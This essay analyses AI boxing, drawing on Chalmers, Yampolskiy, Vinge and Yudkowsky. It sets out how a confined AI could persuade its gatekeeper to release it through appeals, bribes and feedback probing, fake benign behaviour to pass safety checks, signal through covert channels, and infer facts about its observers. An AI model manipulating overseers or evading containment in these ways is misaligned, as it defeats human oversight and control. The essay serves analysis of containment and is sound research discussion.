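# Information Leaks from a Simulated AI and the Risk That It Persuades Its Observers to Release It

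## The idea of keeping an AI inside a sealed simulation

An AI box is any arrangement that keeps an artificial intelligence from acting on the outside world except through channels its makers chose. A computer with no network connection can serve as a box. So can a program that only lets the AI answer questions, in which case the AI is called an oracle. A more ambitious box is a simulated world, an environment that exists only inside a computer, where the AI may do as it likes but cannot affect anything outside. Writers also call this kind of restriction AI confinement or containment, and most of them have in mind a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

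The main reason for boxing an AI is to examine it before trusting it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that even people who have designed a system to be benign will want to verify that it is benign before they allow it unfettered access to our world. He expects that humans will not survive in the long run if a powerful system values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence. Systems produced by learning or simulated evolution are harder to vouch for than directly programmed ones, because their makers control the starting point and the process but influence the result only indirectly. A system with good values may also design a successor with worse ones.

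Intelligence may not bring good values with it. Chalmers traces the hope that it does to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. David Hume held that a being could have any values, however rational it was. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain, and that uncertainty is reason enough to check an AI's values inside the simulation before releasing it.

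An AI with a body is dangerous to observe because it could hurt people or compete with them for space and energy. An AI in a simulated world can do neither directly, and its makers can watch how it behaves in many environments before deciding what to do with it.

### A mind in a simulated town

Suppose a small team simulates a town on a computer. The town has streets, weather, a clinic and a library, and its doctor is an AI. Three people in an office watch the doctor's daily life on a screen. They can also inspect the program that runs the AI.

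The simulated town is the box. The three people are observers, a term for anyone who watches the AI, whether or not they talk to it. One of them is also the gatekeeper because she can connect the doctor to the internet or put it in charge of a robot. Either act would be a release, meaning a human decision to give the AI wider access to the world. A breakout would occur if the doctor found a flaw in the software and got onto the office network without anyone's consent.

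Chalmers considers two ways of building such a place. The team could simulate a physical world in fine detail, including brains, so that the doctor's mind arises from the simulated physics. This would take enormous processing power, and the host computer would limit how fast and capable the doctor could become. Alternatively, the team could give the town a simple physics and run the doctor's mind as a separate program, much as existing virtual worlds do. If the doctor then looked inside its own skull, it would presumably find no brain. Chalmers thinks such minds would probably become dualists, who hold that mind and body are different kinds of thing. This design would help the team because an AI that cannot find its own workings will have a harder time improving them.

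If the observers see that the doctor has undesirable traits, they can leave it in isolation, or slow the simulation's clock while they work on other systems. Chalmers hesitates over switching the town off, since that would be "a form of genocide" if its inhabitants are conscious. If the doctor seems both safe and helpful, the observers release it in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving it a body in our world and access to its own code. The simulation is designed to allow this release, and its makers hope it will happen.

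Much depends on how capable the doctor is. Chalmers writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This scale assumes that intelligence is one thing that people can measure and compare, a simplification that Chalmers grants someone might reject. For a box with a gatekeeper, the narrower skill of understanding and influencing people matters most. A system could be well ahead of humans at mathematics or chip design without being equally far ahead at that.

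### Good, Drexler and Vinge

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is a classic statement of the fear that a machine will outgrow its makers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

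Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before that proviso. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, includes the proviso but objects that Good did not follow his own thought to its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The proviso is also relevant to boxing, although Good did not propose a box in that passage. He imagined people learning from the machine how to control it, so they would have to listen to it and judge whether its advice served them or the machine.

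In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that people could confine superhuman machines in order to examine and use their results safely. The book also proposed a sealed laboratory for containing dangerous molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why such a seal should hold. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a single spark of static electricity would incinerate the device.

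A sealed laboratory is a persuasive defence against things that have to force their way out, but the idea works poorly for a mind. The laboratory is useful only if the researcher learns what happened inside, just as Drexler's confined machines are useful only if someone examines their results. Information therefore has to leave the laboratory, however thick its walls are.

Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", chiefly because a mind that thinks enormously faster than its keepers would have time to find a way to escape. He supported this with an analogy, asking the reader to imagine being locked in at home by very slow masters, but did not prove it. The word "escape" is also imprecise, since an AI can get out of a box in very different ways.

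### How a box fails

Breakout is the failure that engineers know best. The doctor discovers that some odd sequence of actions in the town makes the simulator run code of the doctor's choosing, and escapes without anyone deciding to release it. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The remedies belong to computer security, where the problem is older than most of the writing on superintelligence. IAI's *The AI containment problem* recounts that Butler Lampson posed the "confinement problem" for ordinary programs in 1973.

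An AI can escape by persuading the gatekeeper to release it, without breaking the software that contains it. It might offer her a cure, frighten her, win her sympathy, or present an argument she cannot answer. If it knows she is watching, it can influence her without speaking to her, by choosing what she sees.

A box can also fail without any trickery, when its owners open it because the AI is more useful outside. Chalmers remarks that many of the potential benefits of a greater-than-human AI may lie in its access to the outside world. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it clearly less able than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. He was writing about rules inside the machine's mind, but the owner of a boxed AI faces the same competition. If a rival connects its own doctor to real hospitals, the team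 with the sealed town will see every day what it is giving up by being cautious.

In practice, persuasion and voluntary opening are hard to tell apart. Suppose the doctor develops a vaccine in the town and the gatekeeper wants it for real patients. If the doctor would have done the same work with nobody watching, and the vaccine is as good as it looks, the gatekeeper is opening the box voluntarily for a real benefit. If the doctor chose that disease because it had worked out that her father died of it, it is persuading her. The two cases may look identical on the screen, and she may give the same reasons for her decision in both.

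The subject here is how an AI could persuade its gatekeeper to release it, and the information that makes this possible. This needs separate treatment because making the simulator more secure does not help against it. Even if a team removed every flaw from its simulator, a person would still be able to release the AI, and would be expected to if it seemed safe.

### Outward and inward leaks

Information can cross the town's boundary in either direction. An outward leak is information that passes from the AI to the people outside, including anything they learn by watching it. An inward leak is information that passes from outside to the AI, including facts about people and signs of how they react. The two are easy to confuse because an ordinary conversation contains both.

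| | Outward leak | Inward leak |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | From the AI to the observers | From the outside world to the AI |
| In the town | The team sees the doctor treat a patient, or reads the doctor's diary | The library holds books by real people; the weather improves each time the doctor does something the team likes |
| What it contributes to persuasion | A means of affecting the observers | Knowledge of what would affect them |
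| Price of closing it | The team can no longer check whether the AI is safe | The AI knows less about the world it might one day serve |

Deliberate persuasion requires information to leak both out of the simulation and into it. If nobody ever looks at the town or hears from it, the doctor may understand people perfectly and still have no way to influence them. If the doctor doesn't know that anyone is watching, its suffering might still move an observer to release it out of pity. The outward leak would then have changed a human decision, but the doctor could not have planned this without an inward leak that told it about its observers.

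A one-way arrangement looks attractive because it lets observers gather evidence without giving the AI feedback. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by Chalmers, says that people must be able to observe what happens inside the simulation, but the simulated intelligences must not be able to discern people's reactions, which they could use to persuade people to release them. Chalmers's full ideal, the leakproof simulation, is stricter, since neither the AI nor any information can get out. He concluded that this ideal is unattainable because observing the simulation already lets information out.

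### The premises

The fear that a simulated AI will talk or act its way out of the simulation rests on three claims about minds and people. A fourth claim, about the remedy, could be false even if the other three are true.

1. *Observation influences observers.* Whatever the team sees of the town can change what its members believe or want. Put so weakly, this is hard to deny, since an observation that could change nobody's mind would be useless as a safety check. The dispute is over how much influence can pass through a narrow channel, such as a bare "yes" or "no".

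2. *A capable mind can learn enough about its observers.* To steer the gatekeeper on purpose, the doctor has to work out that she may exist and what would move her. Its evidence might be the library, the design of the town or the team's reactions. Someone can accept the first premise and reject this one, on the ground that a carefully made town would give too little away for any intelligence to work with.

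3. *Persuasion can overcome a firm resolve.* The gatekeeper knows the danger and has made up her mind beforehand to keep the door shut. Evidence that AI systems can shift people's opinions on subjects they care little about goes only part of the way, because the claim concerns a person who is on guard and a single decision with very high stakes.

4. *Hiding information prevents this.* The team can hide facts about people from the doctor, which is an attack on the second premise, or hide much of what the doctor does from the observers, which is an attack on the first. Either might fail because a capable mind reconstructs what the team withheld, or because influence gets through by some route that nobody thought to close. Hiding the doctor's conduct from its observers has a further cost, since they built the town in order to see it.

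## Chalmers's argument that a useful simulation always leaks

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers divides the ways of making a powerful AI safe into internal constraints, which shape its abilities and values, and external constraints, which limit its dealings with people. His main external constraint is a simulated world, but he argues that no such world can be both sealed and useful. He first considers what people learn by watching the AI, then what the AI can learn about them.

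### From watching to release

The argument about observers runs as follows.

1. People should first build AI in a simulated world.
2. The laws of that world should leave no exits. Chalmers calls an exit a "red pill", after the film *The Matrix*, in which swallowing one takes a person out of the simulation.
3. An AI that has no effect on people is of no use or interest to them. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
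4. Observing the simulated world lets information out, and that information affects the observers.
5. The makers also control release.
6. What the makers observe can therefore lead them to release it.

Later writers have singled out Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless". It is impossible if people watch the simulation, because watching is itself a leak. A simulation that nobody watches may be leakproof, but its makers gain nothing from it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) formalizes this second case by defining a contained machine as one whose workings and outputs never leak classified information. Confining a machine completely to a virtual world amounts to classifying everything about the real one, so the machine could not help with any real problem.

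Security engineers usually worry about a different leak. In Lampson's confinement problem, a customer gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else and wants to be sure the owner never learns it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends the problem to AI agents that learn and plan, retells his example. The program could hide the data in the customer's bill for the service, and the owner could recover it from a copy. The bill would then be a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for carrying the data. Lampson advised removing such channels or narrowing them as far as the work allows.

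The leak Chalmers describes goes through the screen that the team deliberately installed. A search for hidden channels will not find it, and removing the screen would end the experiment. The only advice that still applies is to narrow the channel.

The argument so far shows that observing the AI can lead to its release, which is what its makers hope for if the AI is safe. Observation becomes dangerous if the simulated doctor tries to get out by choosing what the three people in the office see, which requires knowing something about them.

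### What the AI knows about people

Chalmers therefore adds a second set of steps.

7. An AI+ that knows people exist and can talk to them can presumably find something to say that will convince them to give it access to our world.
8. An AI++ could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which messages are likely to succeed.
9. It would not even have to talk. An AI++ that had read human texts could model much of our psychology, and could then behave in ways that lead people who are merely watching to let it out.
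10. A leakproof simulation must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as out.

Chalmers's examples of what an AI might say are mostly attractive offers, such as curing disease and ending poverty. The AI could also point to the people who will die in the coming days and months unless it is free to help them. This may be true, in which case each day of caution means deaths that the AI could have prevented. Chalmers adds that an understanding of psychology would open "many other potential paths", which he does not describe.

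The inward leak is now a standard entry in lists of how a box can fail. The 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* includes "information in-leaking" among the weaknesses of confinement because facts about the outside world could help an AI find and exploit vulnerabilities. Its example of bribery, in which an AI offers to cure a guard's relative of an incurable disease in exchange for freedom, requires both an inward and an outward leak.

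Reading human texts requires much less contact with people than holding a conversation. On Chalmers's account, a team that cuts the microphone but leaves novels in the town library has already given an AI++ most of what it needs to persuade its observers to release it. Today's leading models are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, so they have this exposure from the start.

### Where the rule about reactions comes from

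The narrower rule that the AI must not see how people react to it comes from Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), an account of a talk Chalmers gave at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Wood lists four principles from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. He states the rule about reactions when explaining why the simulation has to be leakproof.

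That explanation is in Wood's words. The sentence he quotes from Chalmers is more general: "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". The New Atlantis (2009) also reported on the talk but did not mention reactions. In a comment under his own post, Wood guessed that Chalmers made the rule with Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-playing games in mind, in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

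The 2010 paper has no separate rule about reactions. Chalmers tells the makers not to communicate directly with the AI or give it access to information about us, and he sums this up as "Minimize input". Reactions are a kind of input, so this broader rule covers them, but anyone who treats hiding them as the core of Chalmers's proposal is relying on Wood.

The two rules would lead a team to do different things. The doctor could learn from novels in the library that people grieve for their parents, but it could learn that the gatekeeper is grieving now only from her reactions. A team that only emptied the library could therefore still reveal her grief through its responses, while one that only hid its responses would leave the doctor all the novels.

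### An illustration with 64 appeals

To illustrate what hiding reactions achieves, suppose the doctor can make 64 different appeals to the gatekeeper, and exactly one would move her to release it. The doctor knows all 64 appeals but not which one would work.

Suppose also that the weather in the town improves whenever the team likes what it sees. The doctor divides its list into 32 appeals that involve illness and 32 that do not, and spends a day on a story about illness. If the weather improves, the doctor keeps the first 32. If not, it keeps the others. It then divides the remaining appeals differently and tries again. Each informative reaction carries one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and halves the list. Six such reactions narrow the 64 appeals to the one the doctor should make, before it has made any of them outright.

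Without feedback, the doctor has to guess, so one appeal has a 1 in 64 chance of success and ten different appeals have a 10 in 64 chance. In general, after *r* informative reactions, a doctor that shows *k* different appeals succeeds with probability *k* × 2^*r* / 64, up to a maximum of 1.

| Informative reactions | Appeals still on the list | Chance if it shows 1 | Chance if it shows 4 | Chance if it shows 16 |
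|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hiding two reactions helps as much as showing the gatekeeper only a quarter as many appeals. But if she watches long enough to see all 64, hiding the reactions achieves nothing, because the right appeal will come up anyway. A team that follows the doctor's whole life for a year will see far more than 64 scenes. Hiding reactions protects the team only if the team also limits what it watches, and every such limit weakens the safety check.

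The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A gatekeeper who has heard twenty pleas may distrust the next, which would make blind guessing less effective than the table suggests. Real reactions are also noisy, so the doctor might need many more than six. On the other hand, the gatekeeper may have more than one weakness. If eight of the 64 appeals would work, a doctor that shows five at random with no feedback has about an even chance of hitting one. If none would work, neither feedback nor exposure matters.

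The doctor can get information from general knowledge as well as from reactions. If the library lets it rule out three quarters of the list before it starts, the books have given it two bits, as much as two reactions would. The doctor needs six bits, and it makes no difference where they come from, which is a reason to prefer the paper's broad rule about input to the narrow one in Wood's report.

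The team's reactions are also hard to hide. According to Wood, Chalmers thought in the 2009 talk that simulated evolution was the most plausible route to superintelligence. The paper describes how makers could influence an evolving system's values by selecting for certain sorts of action. Suppose the team runs a thousand simulated towns and breeds each new generation of doctors from the ones it likes. No doctor ever perceives a reaction, but after many generations the survivors are the kind the team approves of, so its tastes have entered the simulation. A reader called gwern wrote under Wood's post that a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data input and meddling. An attentive inhabitant can learn something from each intervention about whoever is intervening.

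### Clues in the design

Even a team that never intervenes gives the AI some information by designing the town. Chalmers accepts that some inferences from the design are unavoidable, and he advises makers to minimise quirks in the design and any hint that the world is designed. He expects an AI++ to find hints that its makers overlooked. In a footnote, he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation, searching for evidence of design that reveals the creators' weaknesses.

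In the simulated town, such evidence might be that the patients have diseases of every human organ but the rest of nature has little detail. A doctor who noticed this could suspect that the town's builders made it to study medicine and that they get ill themselves.

Two of Wood's readers thought that a simulated mind would discover that it was in a simulation. Martin Budden argued that intelligent beings will ask where they came from, find no satisfying answer inside the simulation and grow curious about what lies outside. Gwern pointed out that many ordinary programs have detected whether they were running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one. That record is good evidence that software can learn that it is in a box, but much weaker evidence that it could learn what would persuade the person outside. In the 64-appeals example, knowing that a gatekeeper exists does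 not shorten the list, but knowing that gatekeepers fall ill might halve it.

Chalmers does not estimate how much information a careful design would leak. He says only that an AI++ "might" use the information to devise exit strategies, and that it might also devise strategies based only on the possibility that various sorts of designers exist. This is the least supported part of his case, and the part that someone who trusts careful design will want to challenge.

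### What Chalmers concludes

Confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible, Chalmers writes, and if it wants to escape it almost certainly will.

Chalmers nevertheless advises building AI in virtual worlds. Containment is more likely to work for early systems, at the level of AI and AI+. If their makers avoid red pills and communication, he thinks it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people can observe these systems without giving them control over our world. The method may fail, but it is almost certainly safer than giving the AI a body from the start. The computing power that simulation requires also helps, because a limited host computer limits any intelligence explosion inside it and gives people time to examine the early systems.

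*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes only half of this conclusion, the "impossible, or at least pointless" remark, to support its claim that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. That is fair for superintelligence, but it leaves out what Chalmers recommends for less intelligent systems. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, reports both halves, along with a general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement permanently. He cites Vinge's analogy of the slow masters, Chalmers's argument and Yudkowsky's games as support for that consensus. The consensus was a matter of opinion, since no one had a superintelligence to test it on.

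Chalmers plans a staged release for early systems that turn out well, beginning with limited communication. This is in tension with his argument that even an AI+, if it knows about us and can communicate, can presumably find something to say that will get it out. His optimism about AI+ therefore depends on preventing communication, but the first stage of release allows it. Observers must judge the AI benign just by watching it before that stage begins. Later stages can reveal a mistake, but by then the people who would have to notice it are talking to the AI.

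In a footnote, Chalmers asks when makers should decide to leave bad systems in isolation, and suggests that it may be when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves. His position on ending the simulation seems to have changed. According to The New Atlantis, he told the 2009 audience that people would monitor new intelligences as they came along and terminate undesirable ones. In the 2010 paper, he worries that this would be genocide if the inhabitants are conscious. He has reason to take that possibility seriously, since he favours the view that a system with the right organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of.

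Slowing the simulation's clock instead would reveal little if every process slowed together, because the doctor would have nothing inside the town to measure the change against. But makers who are not allowed to switch off a dangerous AI have to guard it indefinitely. They also have to live with the thought that they are holding someone prisoner, which could itself lead a gatekeeper to release the AI.

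### Whether a boxed mind would become superintelligent

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on Chalmers's paper, and he answered the 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, disputed the argument's basic premise. He held that intelligence is more than information processing and depends on having a body in an environment, so a disembodied mind in a computer would not grow into a superintelligence. If he is right, the people in the office may have a clever program, but never an AI++ that can easily understand what they think and want.

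Chalmers replied that if embodiment is crucial, makers can build it in. They could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power than simulating a brain alone. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values could act like a shortage of resources and slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers found this intriguing, but the only reason he could find to believe it was that values need a rich environment, and an AI in a rich environment would not have the problem.

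This reply seems sufficient to defend the claim that superintelligence is possible, but it creates a difficulty for the box. The simulation was supposed to avoid the need for a robot body, which leaves the rich simulated environment. The easiest way to supply that environment with a culture is to copy ours, with its stories, quarrels and medicine, and the copy would teach the AI a great deal about people. The makers could instead let the simulated minds develop their own culture, but this would take a lot of computing power, and Budden raised the risk under Wood's post that a mind which grew up without us might be too alien to deal with. Heylighen's point therefore still holds in a weaker form. The more a mind needs the world to become intelligent, the harder it is to make it both superintelligent and ignorant of us.

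### Whether it would want to leave

Chalmers's most confident statements are conditional on the AI wanting to get out. He assumes that AI systems have goals, desires and preferences, though he concedes that this "may be a sort of anthropomorphism". He also considers AI that answers questions or carries out tasks and has no goals of its own. Such systems might be a useful first step, but he doubts that the world would stop there, because someone will eventually build AIs with minds like ours, if only by copying a brain.

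One common argument that an AI would want to escape does not assume that it has human feelings. Steve Omohundro, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, used economic theory to argue that intelligent machines will try to acquire resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals, since these help with almost any task. Suppose the simulated doctor cares only about its patients in the town. The town runs on a computer that other people can slow down or stop, so even this doctor has a reason to want some control over that computer. Yampolskiy describes Omohundro's work with the verb "speculate", which seems right, because the argument shows that wanting such control would often be rational, but not that every system people might build will want it.

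The argument also depends on the doctor knowing, or at least suspecting, that the computer exists. A mind that believes the town is the whole world has no reason to try to leave it. Keeping information out of the simulation could therefore remove the motive for escape as well as the means. This supports Chalmers's maxim, though he does not make the point himself. The protection is incomplete, because an AI++ might act on the mere possibility of an outside world. Its effort would depend on how likely it thinks such a world is and what it would give up in the town by trying to reach it.

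Wanting to leave also doesn't show that an AI is dangerous. If the doctor values human life and learns that people outside are dying of diseases it can cure, it has an excellent reason to want out, and the better its values, the stronger that reason is. A benevolent AI would sincerely make the offers that Chalmers imagines, so a gatekeeper who hears them learns very little about whether the AI is dangerous.

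Budden wrote that a mind that evolved in a sealed world would resent us as jailers, while one that grew up in contact with us might see us as dim-witted parents and feel some affection. His prediction depends far more than Omohundro's argument on AIs having feelings like those in human families. But if it is even partly true, the precautions that make an early system easier to contain would also make a later one more hostile.

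### Whether every observer can be moved

Chalmers argues that an AI++ could work out which messages are likely to get it released, then concludes that it will get out if it can communicate and wants to leave. The conclusion does not follow, because there might be no message that would persuade a particular person, and complete knowledge of her psychology would then include that fact. Greater intelligence does not always help. Even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always secures a draw. Chalmers does not show that refusing to release an AI is different. It may well be, since people can be persuaded in many ways, but that is a question about people, and an argument about superintelligence cannot settle it.

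Some people need little persuasion. Budden called the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant after reading a short blog post about it, before any AI had spoken to him. This is only one comment, and he never had the power to release an AI. Still, a team that recruits observers would have to account for people who share his reaction. If any observer can release a simulated doctor alone, the doctor needs to persuade only the most sympathetic one.

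Another way to fill the gap in the argument does not assume that everyone has a hidden weakness. The team built the town to find out whether the doctor is safe, and intends to release the doctor if it is. So even a cautious, level-headed gatekeeper would open the door if the doctor behaved as she would expect a safe and helpful AI to behave. The doctor has to work out what a good doctor would do and keep doing it for as long as she watches, but it doesn't need to know personal facts about her, such as which disease killed her father. An AI with bad values could do this as well as one with good values, if it suspects that it has an audience.

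A firm character is therefore a weak defence. A gatekeeper who sticks strictly to the agreed test will still release an AI that passes it dishonestly. A gatekeeper whom no evidence could move would be safe from persuasion, but would never let the doctor out of the town, however good it is.

### Never opening the door

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, was prepared to accept that trade-off. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) set out to formalise Chalmers's problem by extending Lampson's confinement problem to AI. He defines the AI confinement problem as that of keeping an intelligent system in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement has approved the exchange. A text terminal is a legitimate channel. In an essay for IAI, he gives the example of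 an AI that uses a covert channel by controlling its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code.

Yampolskiy's definition is easier to satisfy than Chalmers's ideal. Chalmers counts everything the observers see as a leak, but Yampolskiy allows information to leave with permission, so a watched simulation can count as confined. This makes confinement a problem that engineers can work on, but watching is just as dangerous as before, because a simulated doctor could still win the gatekeeper over through an approved screen.

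Yampolskiy's protection against that, according to Chalmers, is a policy that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it benign. Yampolskiy does not claim that confinement will hold. In the abstract of his article, he writes only that his confinement protocol "might delay" the harm while humanity benefits from the superintelligence. In the IAI essay, he thinks long-term, secure confinement is unlikely to be possible and hopes to give researchers a little more time.

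Yampolskiy's instruction has an advantage over Chalmers's plan, which counts good behaviour in favour of release and so gives a clever AI a reason to fake it. If no behaviour counts, the gatekeeper can treat any argument for release as a warning. But the rule depends on people following it, and it gives them no answer when the AI offers to save lives that it can save only from outside.

Chalmers was not sure that he agreed. He answered that as technology advances, someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ anyway, and it is better that the first one be benign. This argument is persuasive if rivals are close behind. But it depends on the makers being able to tell when an AI is benign, which is what they built the simulation to find out and what an AI would have most reason to fake. The argument would also work well for a boxed AI seeking release. It could tell its gatekeeper, quite possibly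 truthfully, that a worse AI is about to appear elsewhere and that only a free and friendly one can stop it.

### Simulations that nobody watches

Chalmers returned to the danger of observing a simulation elsewhere in the 2012 reply, while discussing whether we live in one ourselves. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that if we do, our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might start millions at once, leave them running unattended, and gather statistics at the end. They might well devise safeguards that keep the danger from such simulations low, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes.

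Collecting statistics only at the end is a middle option between a watched simulation that leaks and an unwatched one that is pointless. The observer learns something, and the simulated minds have had no chance to adjust their behaviour to the observer's responses. The three people in the office could seal the town for a simulated century, with no screen, and then read a single figure, such as the number of patients the doctor harmed.

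A single figure gives the doctor very little room to make an appeal, but it also gives the team much less to judge by. A doctor that harmed nobody may have been kind, or may have suspected that someone would count. Chalmers was also describing simulators who are far more capable than we are, want to do science, and have no plans to let anyone out. A human team that uses the figure to decide on release is observing the doctor again, and a doctor that wanted to leave would try to produce a low number.

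## Thought experiments about what a sealed mind could learn and say

Chalmers's argument assumes, without demonstrating, that an AI++ could work out what its observers are like from very little evidence, and that it could say or do something that would change the mind of an observer who has resolved not to release it. Writers have argued about both claims mostly by imagining cases.

### A prisoner with more time to think

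In Vinge's analogy, a prisoner is locked in a house with only limited access to data, and the prisoner's masters think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, so a plan that took the prisoner ten years to devise would be ready in a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

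Suppose the doctor in the simulated town thinks this fast. If the gatekeeper takes a minute to type a forty-word message, almost two years pass in the town, and the doctor can spend more than two weeks on each word of the message. The doctor can draft thousands of replies and choose the best. Taking the night to think doesn't remove the gatekeeper's disadvantage, since eight hours give the doctor another nine centuries.

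But the doctor can't get more information from forty words than they contain, however long it studies them. Its experiments on people are also limited by how quickly people react, though a fast mind might learn more from each reaction. In the earlier example, the doctor needed six informative reactions to find the one appeal out of 64 that would work.

Vinge also questioned how much speed alone could achieve. He called a speeded-up human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of a very fast dog's life would add up to any human insight. He used "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind, which he found hard to describe. His escape argument uses only the weak kind, so it works only if the prisoner could, given enough time, think of an idea that would lead to its release. Readers of the analogy can easily accept this because they imagine themselves as the prisoner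 and already know about houses, locks and masters. A doctor who has never met anyone from outside the town lacks the equivalent knowledge. The team also controls the computer's speed and could make the doctor think no faster than they do, if they are willing to wait longer for results.

### Learning physics from a few pictures

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity is the sealed mind, learning from data sent from outside. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one each second as seen from Earth. After a month and a half they have delivered about four million bits, which people recognise as a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and people use it to test their theories about the physics of the world it shows. Much later, the pictures show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word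 "rock".

The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity is probably a simulation on their computer. People study the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, talk their way into internet access and trick someone in the outer world into mixing chemicals that start a chain of self-building machines. The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about 60 billion to one.

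Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. An ideal reasoner with a webcam, he writes, would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He accepts that one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But *n* bits can in principle distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, and a single picture may contain millions of bits.

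In a detailed criticism, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal, perhaps including that solid objects move in three dimensions. The returns then diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds little to the first twenty. The number of bits in a picture is also a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than the same shot from a toy camera.

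The larger problem is that many theories fit the same few pictures. Two apples of different mass fall at the same rate and do not move towards each other. To someone who knows nothing of the Earth, this looks like evidence that masses do *not* attract. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds this pull would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either movement.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The apples might also be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on things by some rule of its own. When simpler explanations like these fit, the true one is an extravagant guess, because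 it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture.

Physicists settled such questions by using purpose-built equipment to isolate one variable at a time, which an AI that can only watch cannot do. titotal then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with programs that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

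Yudkowsky has a partial defence. He wrote that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think it fairly likely. The equations of physics are short, so a reasoner that listed every simple theory would soon reach them. The shadows and highlights on an apple also carry information about light, which might be a better starting point for deriving relativity than the apple's fall. However, the reasoner would also have to infer the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, which take much longer to describe than the laws do. Listing and testing every simple theory would also require more computing power than any real machine has. An AI could do little with the right theory if it were only somewhere on a very long list, so the criticism succeeds against any version of the claim in which the AI could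 act on the theory.

### Learning about people

The doctor needs psychology more than physics to get out of the town. Psychology is harder to deduce because it includes facts about one person, such as the gatekeeper's grief for her father, while a law of nature is short and holds everywhere. Even if the doctor somehow worked out that its makers had evolved on a planet and used tools, they could still have any of a wide range of temperaments.

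Yudkowsky's humans don't have to make this leap, because the senders show them moving pictures of their own world, teach them a language and then talk to them. Humanity also has a planet on which to run experiments, while a boxed AI has only the computer its makers gave it. The story is therefore about keepers who badly underestimate how much information they are letting in, and it lends little support to the idea that a mind could manage without that much information.

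In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example closer to something engineers might try, in which an AI's makers load it only with facts about peptide chemistry. It might use what they included and left out to infer the state of their science, the instruments they can build and something about the brains that designed the studies. This extends Chalmers's point about quirks in a simulation's design to any set of data. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, draws the general lesson that a strong AI may infer much from little apparent access to information. Still, an AI that knew its makers study peptides would be far from knowing how to persuade one of them to release it.

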